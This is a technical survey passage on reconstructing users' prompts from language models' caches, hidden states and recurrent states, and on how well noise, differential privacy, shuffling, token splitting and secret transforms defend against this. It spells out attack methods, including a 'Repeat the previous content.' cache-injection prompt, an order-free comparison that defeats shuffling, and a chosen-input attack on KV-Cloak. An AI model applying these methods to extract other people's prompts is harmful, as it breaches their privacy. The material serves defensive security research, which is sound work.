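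In the injection attack, the attacker loads the whole stolen cache into the model, adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content." and has the model generate a response. This requires no algebra, but the attacker needs the cache of every layer.

The table gives BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. Unrelated text scores below 0.1 here. The second column comes from the models' published configurations. "With profiling" means the attacker first ran known prompts through the model to learn how distances for right and wrong tokens differ.

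| Model | Value width / hidden width | Inversion, first layer | Collision, first / middle / last layer | Collision with profiling | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 4,096 / 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.449 / 0.769 / 0.611 | 1.000 | 0.765 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 / 2,048 | 1.000 | 0.877 / 0.791 / 0.894 | 1.000 | 0.544 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 / 3,072 | 0.055 | 0.782 / 0.668 / 0.820 | 1.000 | 0.540 |
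| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 / 4,096 | 0.071 | 0.873 / 0.652 / 0.764 | 1.000 | 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 512 / 3,584 | 0.229 | 0.918 / 0.552 / 0.783 | 0.983 to 1.000 | 0.422 |

Inversion works on LLaMA-7B because its value matrix is square. It is unclear why inversion also works on Llama-3.2-1B. Luo, Shao and colleagues attribute this to a projection whose rank is high relative to the model's width, but the 1B model's values are only a quarter as wide as its hidden states. That ratio is the same in the 8B model and higher in the 3B model, and inversion failed on both.

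Inversion scored about 0.1 or less in the middle and last layers of every model. Even a perfect inverse would return a hidden state in those layers, which it makes little sense to compare with token embeddings. If the matrix is square, however, the attacker could pass the recovered states to one of the search methods described earlier.

The plain collision attack did badly on LLaMA-7B's first layer. Inversion recovered the text perfectly from the same layer, so the attack's stopping rule, rather than missing information, probably caused the errors. By chance, about 0.13% of wrong tokens pass the three-standard-deviation test. If the attack tries 63 wrong tokens before the right one, it picks the right one only about 92% of the time, and each mistake makes later ones more likely. A stricter threshold can make the attack reject the right token instead. On Llama-3.2-1B's first layer, the score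 was 0.531 with a threshold of two standard deviations, 0.877 with three and 0.719 with four, while the average time rose from 1.2 to 21.6 seconds.

Profiling lets the attacker choose a better threshold. Let τ be the threshold and *r* the position of the right token in the list of candidates. The chance of success is then

$$P(d_{\text{wrong}} > \tau)^{\,r-1}\; P(d_{\text{right}} < \tau)$$

where *d* is the distance between a candidate's cache entry and the stolen one. The nearly perfect scores in the table depend on this step.

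The attacks also depend on having the right weights. Luo, Shao and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek fine-tuned, using only the original model's weights. With profiling, the attack scored 0.894 in the first layer, 0.258 in the middle layer and 0.762 in the last. Without profiling, it scored 0.492 in the middle layer, so a threshold tuned for the wrong conditions can make the attack worse.

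Using LLaMA-7B's weights against Llama-2-7B failed, with scores below 0.1. Luo, Shao and colleagues call this an architectural mismatch, but the two models have essentially the same architecture. Meta trained them separately, so their weights are unrelated.

Injection recovers the gist more often than the exact words. Luo, Shao and colleagues suggest that it works best on LLaMA-7B because multi-head attention keeps more of the context, but the evidence is weak because they compared only one model with multi-head attention. They also attribute injection's success to the models' training to follow instructions, but LLaMA-7B had no such training.

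### Reading tokens from a compressed cache

Unlike Luo, Shao and colleagues, Kvedaras and Rasymas tested a model with latent attention. They were working on a different problem, which was how to switch a conversation from one model to another without having the second model reprocess it. They trained linear maps that translate the first model's cache into the second model's format.

Translating from Kimi-VL to Kimi-Linear preserved the general content of the prompt but not exact details. When the prompt contained a six-digit access code, Kimi-Linear repeated the whole code in only 9 of 100 cases, although it got about 60% of the digits right. Kvedaras and Rasymas then computed Kimi-VL's first-layer latent for each of the 163,840 tokens in its vocabulary, matched every cached latent to the nearest one, and gave the translator the resulting tokens. With these, Kimi-Linear repeated the code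 in 99 of 100 cases. The projection from the 2,048-entry hidden state to the 576-entry latent discards at least 1,472 dimensions, but the latent still identifies the token.

They also tested a very simple decoder on every layer. A linear map, fitted to examples, estimates a token's embedding from one cached vector, and the decoder picks the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. On Kimi-VL's first layer, its accuracy was 1.000, even for tokens not among the examples. On the next two layers it was 0.975 and 0.934. Elsewhere, across all the models tested, accuracy was typically 0.5 to 0.8, with a dip in the middle layers, and never fell below 0.20.

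Like Luo, Shao and colleagues' inversion, this decoder has to estimate a wide vector from a narrow one. A pseudoinverse sets the null-space part of the wide vector to zero, but a map fitted to real tokens can learn what that part usually is for a given visible part. This may be why the decoder works better than the inversion when the cache is narrow.

Kvedaras and Rasymas call the accuracies lower bounds because the linear decoder processes each position separately, without using the rest of the text. With profiling, the collision attack recovered almost everything from the middle layers of grouped-query models, so a low score for the linear decoder there doesn't mean the information is gone.

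The table lookup fails if the first layer is recurrent, as in Kimi-Linear. That model's first attention layer is its fourth layer, and by then each position already contains information from earlier tokens. Kvedaras and Rasymas had to supply the tokens separately when translating from this model. An attacker with the weights could still try the collision attack on its attention layers.

### What a recurrent state retains

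A recurrent layer doesn't add an entry for each token. It updates one matrix *S* per head. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the update for Gated DeltaNet, the kind of layer that recent Qwen models use:

$$S' = \alpha\,(I - \beta k k^\top)\,S + \beta\,k v^\top$$

The decay α shrinks everything already in the state. The rest of the formula replaces what the state holds in the direction of the new key *k* with the new value *v*, and β controls how complete the replacement is. The layer reads the state by multiplying it by a query.

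Suppose α and β are 1, keys have two entries and each value is a single number. The state then has two entries and starts at (0, 0). A token with key (1, 0) and value 5 changes it to (5, 0), and a second token with key (0, 1) and value 4 changes it to (5, 4). Both values are still readable. A third token with key (0.6, 0.8) and value 10 changes the state to (7.28, 7.04). Reading with the first key now returns 7.28 instead of 5, and the state's two numbers can't determine three unknown values.

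A real model has many heads and layers, so its state can hold far more. Kimi-Linear's recurrent state occupies about 42 mebibytes regardless of prompt length, while Qwen3-8B's attention cache grows by 147 kilobytes per token, reaching 14.7 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens. Based on the number of bits alone, 42 mebibytes could distinguish all prompts of up to about 20 million tokens, but decay and overwriting are likely to lose details at much shorter lengths.

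A recurrent state's fixed size also makes it harder to delete a token, because the state has no separate entry for each one. An operator can remove a token's entry from an attention cache, although later entries may still depend on that token.

Fu and colleagues tested what an observer could learn from a small part of a recurrent state. They gave Qwen3.5-2B invented personal histories that contained a private condition, a secret word and rules for answering certain commands. The observer had access to 8,192 of the state's 4.7 million numbers (0.17%) and saw each only as the number of ones in an 8-bit code, from 0 to 8. A linear classifier trained on 384 people then chose among four options for each fact about 128 other people, whose histories were worded differently.

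| Target | First run | Second run | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private condition | 83.6% | 89.1% | 25% |
| Secret word | 43.0% | 33.6% | 25% |
| Both | 36.7% | 29.7% | 6.25% |
| Three answering rules, each | 35.2% to 50.0% | 40.6% to 47.7% | 25% |

The condition was still partly readable after 24 more turns about public topics. The original classifier identified it for 42.2% of people, compared with 21.1% for matched histories that contained a different condition. Fu and colleagues didn't retrain the classifier, so some of the decline may come from a change in how the state represents the condition.

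The state also revealed information that nobody had stated outright. A similar observer, given the raw numbers instead of the counts, estimated the ages of 300 synthetic authors from their comments with an average error of 6.6 years. Always guessing the median age gave an average error of 11.3 years.

Fu and colleagues then tried to infer private facts from power consumption rather than from the state itself. They programmed a circuit board to repeat the calculation that reads the state many times, and recorded its power use under controlled laboratory conditions. From these recordings, a classifier identified the condition for 51 of 64 new people and the secret word for 49. Guessing would average 16 correct answers for each.

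A test on an Nvidia A100 GPU was closer to a real service. The model activates only some of its feed-forward networks for each token, and the retained state influences which ones. Activating more of them takes longer, and an account without access to the private text could estimate the running time from the card's power readings. The average error in estimating a person's age was 7.8 years when only the recurrent state differed between people and 9.6 years when the service kept complete session caches, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the median age. With complete caches, the attacker also had to be able to add public text to the victims' sessions repeatedly.

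In these attacks, the observer trains on labelled examples to choose among known answers or estimate a known attribute. None of them reconstructs a prompt, which is much harder. But Fu and colleagues gave the observer very little of the state, so their results don't show how much text an observer with the whole state could recover.

Kvedaras and Rasymas tested complete states differently, by emptying one part of a hybrid model at a time. When they emptied the attention cache but left the recurrent states, the model could no longer repeat any of the access codes. It also failed when they emptied the recurrent states but left the cache. These models are trained with both parts present, so emptying either one may disrupt the model even if the other still holds the code.

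An attacker who has the final recurrent state is in much the same position as one who has the last token's hidden state. An attacker who copied the recurrent state before and after a single new token could search for that token alone. In a hybrid model, the prompt is easier to recover from the attention layers' caches, if the attacker has them.

### When attention runs in both directions

The sequential search fails on encoders such as BERT, where every position attends to the whole text, but other forms of recovery can still work.

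Suppose the earlier model, with tokens A, B and C and embeddings 1, 2 and 4, has a layer that adds the average of all embeddings in the prompt, including later ones. For "B A C", the states are 4.33, 3.33 and 6.33, which together are enough to recover the prompt. They add up to 14, which is twice the sum of the embeddings, so the average embedding is 7/3. Subtracting it from each state gives 2, 1 and 4, the embeddings of B, A and C.

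A real encoder isn't linear, but an attacker can still adjust the guesses for all positions together, as the joint optimisation attacks do. Those attacks were tested mainly on decoder-only models, so their success rates may not hold for encoders. Luo, Yu and Xiao's classifier is more direct evidence, because it also recovered most tokens from BERT, an encoder.

Two-way attention doesn't protect the first layer's keys and values either, because the layer computes them before it combines information from different positions. An attacker who has them can use the same table lookup, with a separate table for each position if the encoder adds position vectors to its embeddings.

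Many systems keep only one pooled encoder vector for a whole text. That vector can be enough to reconstruct the text, as Morris and colleagues showed with Vec2Text in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). However, the injectivity theorem doesn't cover encoders, so two texts could in principle share a vector.

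## Are deeper and larger models harder to invert?

A hidden state can be hard to invert because it no longer contains the prompt, because an attack fails to recover a prompt that is still there, or because recovering it takes too much computation. Results on depth seem to conflict unless we distinguish these reasons. Dong and colleagues exactly recovered 52.6% of short prompts from layer 2 of a 32-layer Llama 2 model, but only 4.0% from layer 32. Luo and colleagues also found early layers more vulnerable than late ones. Yet Thomas and colleagues recovered 99.7% of passages from layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 32 layers.

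### Does depth remove information?

The states at all positions of one layer determine the states of every later layer. Anyone with the weights and the layer-16 states can compute the layer-24 states by running layers 17 to 24. A later layer therefore can't contain more information about the prompt than an earlier one.

A deeper layer's activations could contain less information about the input than an earlier layer's, but the injectivity theorem implies that in exact arithmetic they almost never do. Rounding can still destroy information, as in von Strauss's test with 4-bit activations.

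Lost information can't fully explain Dong and colleagues' results on Llama 2:

| Layer | Attack | Token F1 | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding Recovery | 88.2 | 52.6 |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 82.6 | 48.2 |
| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 69.1 | 31.7 |
| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 75.3 | 27.4 |
| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 56.0 | 4.0 |

F1 is higher at layer 24 than at layer 16, although layer 16 contains at least as much information, so the attack must have missed some of the information at layer 16. An attacker with the layer-16 states could probably do better by computing the layer-24 states and attacking those. Dong and colleagues noticed that the attack stopped improving after 20,000 steps at layer 16 but kept improving until about 30,000 at layer 24. They did not identify the cause.

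The rows also differ in more than depth. The result for layer 2 comes from a different attack, and the attacks on the deeper layers used a learning rate ten times as high. A lower rate didn't help at layer 16, but in later tests on Llama-3 the lowest rate worked best.

In Słowikowski and Majewski's comparison, SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts from the last layer of GPT-2 Small, so the drop at layer 32 doesn't show that last layers in general lose the prompt.

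### Why some attacks get worse with depth

Joint optimisation, which adjusts the guesses for all positions at once, calculates how each embedding affects the observed states. By the chain rule, this gradient is a product with one factor for each layer, so it can grow quickly with depth. Dong and colleagues measured a gradient magnitude of about 10¹² for Embedding Recovery at layer 8, which is what eight layers would produce if each multiplied the gradient by 32. Token Basis Selection limits the gradient's growth, but it can still get stuck in a local minimum.

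Better methods remove most of the effect of depth. Qu and colleagues attacked Llama-65B, which has 80 layers, and recovered 93.2% of tokens after 16 layers, 91.0% after 32, 89.9% after 48 and 87.5% after 64. The share of names and other key terms recovered completely fell more, from 77.3% to 65.5%, because one wrong token makes the whole term wrong.

They also varied the method while keeping the depth at 60 layers:

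| How the attack optimises | Nearest token | Candidates checked by running the model |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 38.5% | 65.1% |
| Penalty for straying from real embeddings | 54.9% | 88.4% |

Changing the method raised accuracy by 50 percentage points, while adding 48 layers lowered it by less than six. Depth still has some effect because the attack checks only about 20 candidates per position, made up of the ten nearest embeddings and ten predictions from a language model. If poor optimisation leaves the right token off this list, the check can't find it.

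Sequential search can't get stuck in a local minimum, because it only runs candidates forward through the model and chooses from a finite list. In SipIt, a misleading gradient changes only the order in which candidates are tried, so it slows the search without reducing accuracy. Nikolaou and colleagues also clip any gradient whose norm exceeds 1.

The magnification that disrupts gradients can help sequential search, because it moves the candidates' states apart. Nikolaou and colleagues continued each of 100 prompts with 1,000 different tokens and measured the smallest distance between the resulting GPT-2 states. This distance grew on average from 1.85 after the first layer to 4.64 after the twelfth. In their collision search on Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' last-token states rose from 0.001 in the first layer to 0.129 in a middle layer and 0.620 in the last.

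But rounding errors grow too. In Thomas and colleagues' attack on the same model, the best matching threshold was 260 times as high at layer 26 as at layer 1. The smallest distance between prompts grew 129-fold by the middle layer and 620-fold by the last. These figures come from different prompts and distance measures, but they suggest that the gaps between prompts grow at roughly the same rate as the rounding errors. Late layers would then be about as easy to search as early ones, which fits the nearly perfect results.

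### Trained decoders and depth

Each layer adds context to a token's hidden state, so the token itself probably accounts for less of the state in later layers. Luo and colleagues' classifier would then need more examples to recognise the token. This would explain why their attack with few queries did much worse in the last layers, while their attack with plenty of similar text worked at every layer.

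*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), by contrast, recovered both the gist and the details of text better from middle and late layers than from early ones. It trained language models to turn activations into text, using six layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small. Recovery improved steadily with depth for some kinds of text, but levelled off or fluctuated after the middle layers for others.

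The two findings are compatible. The context that later layers add to a state makes its own token harder to pick out, but should make the surrounding text easier to summarise. A single position can gain information about the input with depth, even though all the positions together can't.

### What does it cost to search a larger model?

If the attacker stores the keys and values of tokens already recovered, each test of a candidate uses every weight up to the attacked layer about once. The number of multiplications is therefore roughly

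$$N \times m \times P_\ell$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, $m$ is the average number of candidates tested per token, and $P_\ell$ is the number of weights in the first $\ell$ layers. This leaves out the cost of choosing candidates and of comparing each one with earlier tokens.

The figures below compare two Llama models for a 50-token prompt and states from the last layer. The weights come from the models' published configurations, and the number of tests assumes 100 candidates per token, as Thomas and colleagues found on smaller models.

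| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a hidden state | 4,096 | 8,192 | 2 |
| Layers | 32 | 80 | 2.5 |
| Weights per layer | 218 million | 856 million | 3.9 |
| Weights in all layers | 7.0 billion | 68.5 billion | 9.8 |
| Vocabulary | 128,256 | 128,256 | 1 |
| Candidates tested | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Multiplications | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 9.8 |

The computation grows in proportion to the number of layers, but roughly with the square of the width. An attacker with states from layer 10 of both models would therefore need 3.9 times as much computation for the larger one, not 9.8 times. The total parameter count is a less exact guide because it includes the embedding table and the final scoring matrix, and these tests involve no multiplication by either.

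On the 70B model, Thomas and colleagues' two-minute search might therefore take about 20 minutes, though this is a rough guess. At full speed, a data-centre graphics card such as Nvidia's A100 could do the 8B model's multiplications in well under a second, so most of the two minutes was probably overhead, which may grow more slowly than the multiplications do. Memory may be a bigger obstacle, because the 70B model's layers take up about 137 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

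SipIt's measured running time grew less with depth than this formula suggests. On GPT-2 Small, it rose only slightly from the first layer to the twelfth, even though each test at the twelfth involves 12 times as many weights. Nikolaou and colleagues suspect that the search needs fewer tests at deeper layers because the states there guide it better. Some of the work, such as ranking all the token embeddings by their distance from the trial vector, also doesn't depend on depth.

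A larger vocabulary affects SipIt more directly. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have layers of the same shape, but Llama's vocabulary is four times as large. Nikolaou and colleagues tested both on sentences that the two tokenizers split the same way. On average, SipIt took 73 seconds and tried 0.21% of the vocabulary with Mistral, and took 345 seconds and tried 0.22% with Llama. When SipIt tries likely tokens first, the number of tests depends mainly on how predictable the text is, so vocabulary size should matter most for passwords and other random strings.

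Longer prompts need proportionally more tests, and each test also involves comparing the candidate with all earlier tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, this comparison takes less computation than the multiplications by the weights until about 27,000 tokens. At Thomas and colleagues' speed, reconstructing a prompt of 4,112 tokens, the longest that Dong and colleagues attacked, would take a little under three hours.

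A longer prompt would also offer more chances for a mistake. In Thomas and colleagues' test at layer 26, 3 in 1,000 passages of up to 50 tokens failed. At that rate, about one in five of these longer prompts would contain an error, though the attacker could usually notice and correct it.

### What have tests on larger models found?

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in two larger models with weights rounded to 4 bits and found none. The table shows the smallest distances between last-token states in these models and, for comparison, in two smaller models rounded the same way.

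| Model | Parameters | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | not reported | not reported | 18.368 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | not reported | not reported | 2.281 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The distance is larger in the bigger Llama model but smaller in the bigger Phi model. In the Gemma 3 family, distances generally grew from 1 to 12 billion parameters. Wider states also tend to be further apart because they have more entries. Dividing by the square root of the width brings the two Llama models much closer together, at about 0.036 for the 8B model and 0.044 for the 70B one. These results give no reason to expect more collisions in larger models, but they also don't show that larger models separate prompts better.

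Dong and colleagues used Token Basis Selection to recover counselling messages from Llama-3.3-70B with an F1 of 88.3, compared with 78.5 for Llama-3-8B with the same settings. They suggest that wider states retain more information. But the 8B model reached 90.6 with a lower learning rate and 97.9 with its best settings. The 70B result also has a standard error of 5.2 points, so even the comparison with equal settings is uncertain.

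Their trained decoder was just as sensitive to its settings. When they limited training texts to 256 tokens, which worked best for the 8B model, F1 on counselling messages was only 55.6 for the 70B model. A limit of 512 tokens raised it to 90.8, slightly above the 89 reached on the 8B model. Testing only the 256-token limit would have made the larger model seem much safer.

Model size had a modest effect in Qu and colleagues' attacks on LoRA-modified models. The attacks recovered 85.4% of tokens in airline reviews from a 65-billion-parameter model and 89.9% from one with 30 billion. The smaller model also has fewer layers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of width and depth.

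Models of the same size can differ more than this. Dong and colleagues exactly recovered 12.9% of long programming prompts from the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and 64% of the same kind of prompts from the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has the same architecture. Both models were easier to invert than Llama-3-8B. Dong and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen has attention biases and Llama doesn't, but that can't explain the gap between the two Qwen models.

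A trained decoder doesn't have to be large to attack a large model. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with an extra round of training did better on Mistral-Small's activations from layer 11 onwards than a decoder based on Mistral-Small itself. The larger decoder did better than the Qwen model once it had a comparable extra round.

### Which models and prompts remain untested?

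These papers test exact sequential recovery on models with up to about eight billion parameters, and nearly all of the prompts had 50 tokens or fewer. SipIt's tests with up to 200 tokens used GPT-2 Small, the only model that Słowikowski and Majewski attacked in 2026.

Joint optimisation has been applied to models with up to 70 billion parameters, but the 4,112-token prompt was recovered from an 8B model. Petals can run models with up to 405 billion parameters. Testing each candidate on Llama-3.1-405B would take about 58 times as much computation as on the 8B model, according to the compute formula, which would still be feasible for a short, valuable prompt. None of these papers tested inversion on a model that large.

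None of these papers reports inverting the hidden states of a mixture-of-experts model either. Each layer of such a model has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Nikolaou and colleagues include several of these models, such as Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, in their list of activation functions, but smooth activation functions aren't enough for their theorem. A slight change in the weights can change which experts the router picks, and the state can then jump. For any fixed choice of experts the state is still analytic, so the earlier argument for untrained ReLU transformers should work too, but the proof for training doesn't carry over directly.

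Sequential search on a mixture-of-experts model should take little compute for the model's size, because each test uses only the selected experts. The attacker still needs every expert available, since different candidates may activate different ones. Rounding could cause more trouble than in an ordinary model. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny numerical difference between the attacker's hardware and the victim's could change which one the router selects. The correct token's state might then miss the matching threshold by a wide margin.

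## Which defences prevent reconstruction?

Depth and size don't reliably protect a prompt, so a system that sends hidden states to someone else needs a deliberate defence. The defences that need the least computation disturb or scramble the states but leave them usable by the next machine. Most of them fail because states that are useful to the model usually still identify the prompt.

### Noise, dropout and rounding

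The simplest defence adds random numbers to the embeddings or hidden states before they leave the user's device. It confuses a search over candidate tokens if the noisy state ends up closer to a wrong token's state than to the right one's. Suppose these two candidate states are a distance *g* apart, and the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of σ. Only the part of the noise that points from the right candidate towards the wrong one matters. This part also has a standard deviation of σ, however many entries the state has, so the wrong candidate is closer with probability

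$$P\left(Z > \frac{g}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where *Z* is a standard normal variable.

With *g* = 1, σ = 0.1 and 4,096 entries, the noise vector has a length of about 6.4, more than six times the gap. Yet a given wrong candidate is closer than the right one only about three times in ten million. Even if all 128,255 wrong tokens in Llama-3's vocabulary had the same gap, the nearest candidate would be right more than 96% of the time. With σ = 0.25, nearly 3,000 wrong tokens would be closer on average and the search would fail, but the model's remaining layers would receive the same noise.

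Thomas and colleagues tested several disturbances against their token-by-token search on Gemma-2-2B. They scored the reconstructions with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order and equals 1 for identical texts. The table gives the best ROUGE-L score across six layers and the model's performance on LiveBench, a general test of language, reasoning and mathematics.

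| Defence | ROUGE-L | Model quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise in the embeddings, σ = 0.01 | 0.93 | 101.4% |
| Noise in the embeddings, σ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 5.8% |
| Random vector before the prompt | 0.93 | 102.9% |
| Model rounded to 8 bits | 0.89 | 97.6% |
| Model rounded to 4 bits | 0.88 | 92.2% |

Scores slightly above 100% are within the benchmark's normal variation. The stronger noise made the model almost unusable, but the attack still recovered most of the text. The attacker only has to find the nearest token at one layer, whereas the model has to produce a sensible answer after the noise has passed through all its layers.

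Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern with their trained decoder, which they used to reconstruct counselling messages from activations after layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. They measured the model's quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. Adding noise with σ = 0.01 to the embeddings reduced the model's score to below 40% but hardly affected the decoder. Noise with σ = 0.05 or more stopped the decoder but also reduced the model's score to the level of guessing. In Gemma, noise with σ = 0.01 did no measurable harm, probably because the two models' embeddings differ in scale. Engineers therefore can't copy a noise level from one model to another.

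Dropout sets a random share of the numbers in a state to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. When Dong and colleagues dropped 70% or more of the numbers, the model did little better than guessing, while the reconstructions still had an embedding similarity above 70. That similarity is weak evidence of a successful attack, since even a reconstruction with no correct tokens can score above 60. But the result counts against dropout as a defence, because the model became useless before the attack was shown to fail.

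Rounding the model to 8 or 4 bits left the decoder's results almost unchanged. Dong and colleagues also suggest varying the widths of a model's layers so that the narrow ones discard information. They didn't test this, and the layers might have to be extremely narrow, since even Kimi-VL's 576-entry cache vectors identify their tokens in the first layer.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy adds noise with a formal guarantee. A randomised method *M* is ε-differentially private if

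$$P(M(x)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(x')\in S)$$

for every set *S* of possible outputs and every two inputs *x* and *x′* that count as neighbours. Seeing the output can then change the odds between these two inputs by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. If two prompts seemed equally likely beforehand and ε is 1, an attacker can become at most 73% sure of either one. This limit holds whatever else the attacker knows and however much computing power they have.

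The guarantee depends on which inputs count as neighbours. If any two prompts count, the server must receive almost the same thing for every prompt, so what it receives contains little useful information about the prompt. If only prompts that differ in one token count, the method can hide a single word but still reveal what the rest of the message is about.

Dong and colleagues tested Laplace noise, whose scale is the largest possible change in the protected value divided by ε. In one test, they limited the numbers in the hidden states to between −200 and 200 before adding noise, so each could change by at most 400. At ε = 5,000, the noise slightly reduced the model's quality but did not make the trained decoder less effective. Their optimisation attack, Token Basis Selection, recovered nothing meaningful even at the highest ε they tried, which adds the least noise, so it is much more sensitive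 to noise than the decoder.

However, an ε of 5,000 lets the odds change by a factor of $e^{5000}$, which is no meaningful protection. The noise at that setting has a scale of only 0.08. An ε of 1 would need a scale of 400, twice the largest value that any number in the state can take, and would protect just one of the state's 4,096 numbers. The experiment therefore shows that mild noise fails and that a small ε would make this model useless. It doesn't show that an attacker can break differential privacy with a small ε.

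### Shuffling the states

The schemes PermLLM, STIP and Centaur let another party compute on shuffled hidden states. Shuffling takes little compute and doesn't have to change the model's answer. A function such as GELU acts on each number separately, so one party can apply it to shuffled numbers and another can restore their order afterwards.

For softmax and normalisation, PermLLM shuffles the order of the positions and also the numbers within each position's vector. With *N* positions and *d* numbers per vector, there are

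$$N!\,(d!)^N$$

possible arrangements. A single vector of 4,096 numbers has more than 10¹³'⁰⁰⁰. In STIP, the model's developer shuffles the weights and tells the user how to shuffle the embeddings to match, so that the server can run the model without ever seeing the original order. Centaur uses cryptography for most of the attention step but still reveals shuffled states when it computes nonlinear functions. The designers of all three schemes argue that nobody could try so many arrangements.

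An attacker doesn't have to find the right order, though. Thomas and colleagues changed their search to ignore order when comparing states. For example, (4, 1, 3) and its shuffled version (3, 4, 1) both become (1, 3, 4) when sorted. Order accounts for about 43,000 of the 65,536 bits in a state of 4,096 numbers, so the sorted list can still hold about 22,000 bits, far more than the 17 needed to identify a token.

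Shuffling the positions fails because causal attention lets an attacker recover the tokens in order. In the earlier three-token example, the prompt "B A C" has the states 4, 2.5 and 6.33, which the attacker might receive as 6.33, 4 and 2.5. The possible first tokens would give 2, 4 or 8. Only 4, the value for B, is among the observed states, so the first token is B. After B, the candidates A, B and C would give 2.5, 4 and 7. Only 2.5 is among the two remaining states, so the second token is A. The last state, 6.33, then identifies the third token as C.

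Thomas and colleagues repeated their main test on shuffled states. When they shuffled both the positions and the numbers within each vector, the attack still recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of passages perfectly, depending on the model and layer. They didn't break a shuffle that can move any number to any place in the whole set of states. PermLLM uses that stronger shuffle for some functions but can't use it for softmax or normalisation, which need the numbers of each vector to stay together.

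STIP and Centaur also hide the embedding table from the server, which makes candidates harder to compute. But many models reuse that table as their final scoring matrix, and the server has a shuffled copy of that matrix. The server could also collect embeddings from the requests it handles.

The STIP and Centaur papers also make a statistical argument. They cite a theorem that a shuffled random projection of a vector has, on average, a lower distance correlation with the original than a projection onto a single number does. Distance correlation measures how strongly two random quantities depend on each other. The papers conclude that shuffled states reveal less than one number would. Thomas and colleagues object that one number can be enough to identify the prompt, as it was when the row (2, 1) separated four possible prompts. The theorem also concerns averages over random projections and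 does not account for attention, which the attack relies on.

Combining shuffling with slight noise worked much better than either alone. With noise of σ = 0.01, ROUGE-L fell from 0.93 for unshuffled states to 0.07 for shuffled ones, with no measurable loss of quality. Rounding helped much less, and scores stayed at 0.71 or more even for shuffled states. Thomas and colleagues warn that a better attack might still defeat the combination of noise and shuffling. One candidate is the classifier described earlier, which doesn't need the order of the positions. If only the positions are shuffled, it might recover the words of a prompt without their order.

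### Dividing the tokens among several parties

*Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the hidden states by position so that no single party receives them all. Most of a transformer's work treats positions separately, so different machines, or nodes, can each handle some of them. A second group of nodes computes attention from parts of the queries, keys and values. Each attention node returns a weighted average of its values and the total weight behind it. If one returns 2 with a weight of 1 and another returns 5 with a weight of 3, the combined result is (2 × 1 + 5 × 3)/4 = 4.25. This is exactly what a single machine would have computed, so the model loses no quality.

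Each node in the first group receives blocks of neighbouring tokens with large gaps between them. With eight nodes and blocks of eight tokens, the first node gets tokens 1 to 8, then 65 to 72, and so on. An attacker at this node would have to guess all 56 tokens in a gap at once.

Small gaps offer much less protection. If two nodes hold tokens in blocks of two, each node can look up its own tokens, so only two unknown tokens lie between its blocks. That is one fewer than the three that Thomas and colleagues estimate an attacker can't search at once, although they calculate that this setup reaches that limit. Gemma's vocabulary allows about 66 billion pairs, but an attacker would need to try at most 10,000 if a language model ranked the right token among the top 100 at both positions.

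Thomas and colleagues also trained Gemma-2-2B to fill in the missing text from one node's first-layer states. ROUGE-L was 0.70 with four nodes and single-token blocks, 0.22 with eight nodes and eight-token blocks, and 0.14 with 24 nodes and eight-token blocks. Longer blocks make reconstruction harder because a missing phrase is harder to guess than a missing word.

Cascade's protection is limited because each node receives its own tokens in full. With eight nodes, each receives about an eighth of the prompt, which might include a name or part of a password. Thomas and colleagues advise against using Cascade alone when every token must stay secret. Cascade also depends on the nodes not pooling what they receive, since together they have the whole prompt. Thomas and colleagues describe Cascade as up to 100 times faster than cryptographic schemes, with less than 1/150 of the communication. However,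 the evidence for its security comes from tests against known attacks, whereas the cryptographic schemes have mathematical proofs.

### Secret linear transforms

KV-Cloak protects stored attention caches by mixing their numbers with secret matrices as well as shuffling them. It divides the cache into blocks of *b* tokens, usually 16. Let *V* be a matrix whose rows are the value vectors of one block. KV-Cloak stores

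$$C = SP(VM + A)$$

where *M* and *S* are secret matrices that mix the columns and rows, *P* shuffles the rows, and *A* adds a marker to one row so that an authorised user can undo the shuffle. Only *P* changes from block to block. For 16 tokens it has 16!, or about 21 trillion, possible values, which KV-Cloak's designers count as a barrier to recovery.

Yi and colleagues found that this count falls sharply when an attacker chooses the input. If every token in a block is the same, every row of *V* is the same in the first layer, so shuffling the rows changes nothing and only the marker's position varies. For example, if a block has three tokens with the value 5 and the marker adds 1, the six possible shuffles produce only three results, (6, 5, 5), (5, 6, 5) and (5, 5, 6). In general, the *b*! shuffles of a block of *b* identical tokens produce only *b* distinct results. The repeated data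 cancel out in the differences between these results, which reveals how the reused secrets act. An attacker who learns this from their own prompt can then remove the protection from other people's blocks.

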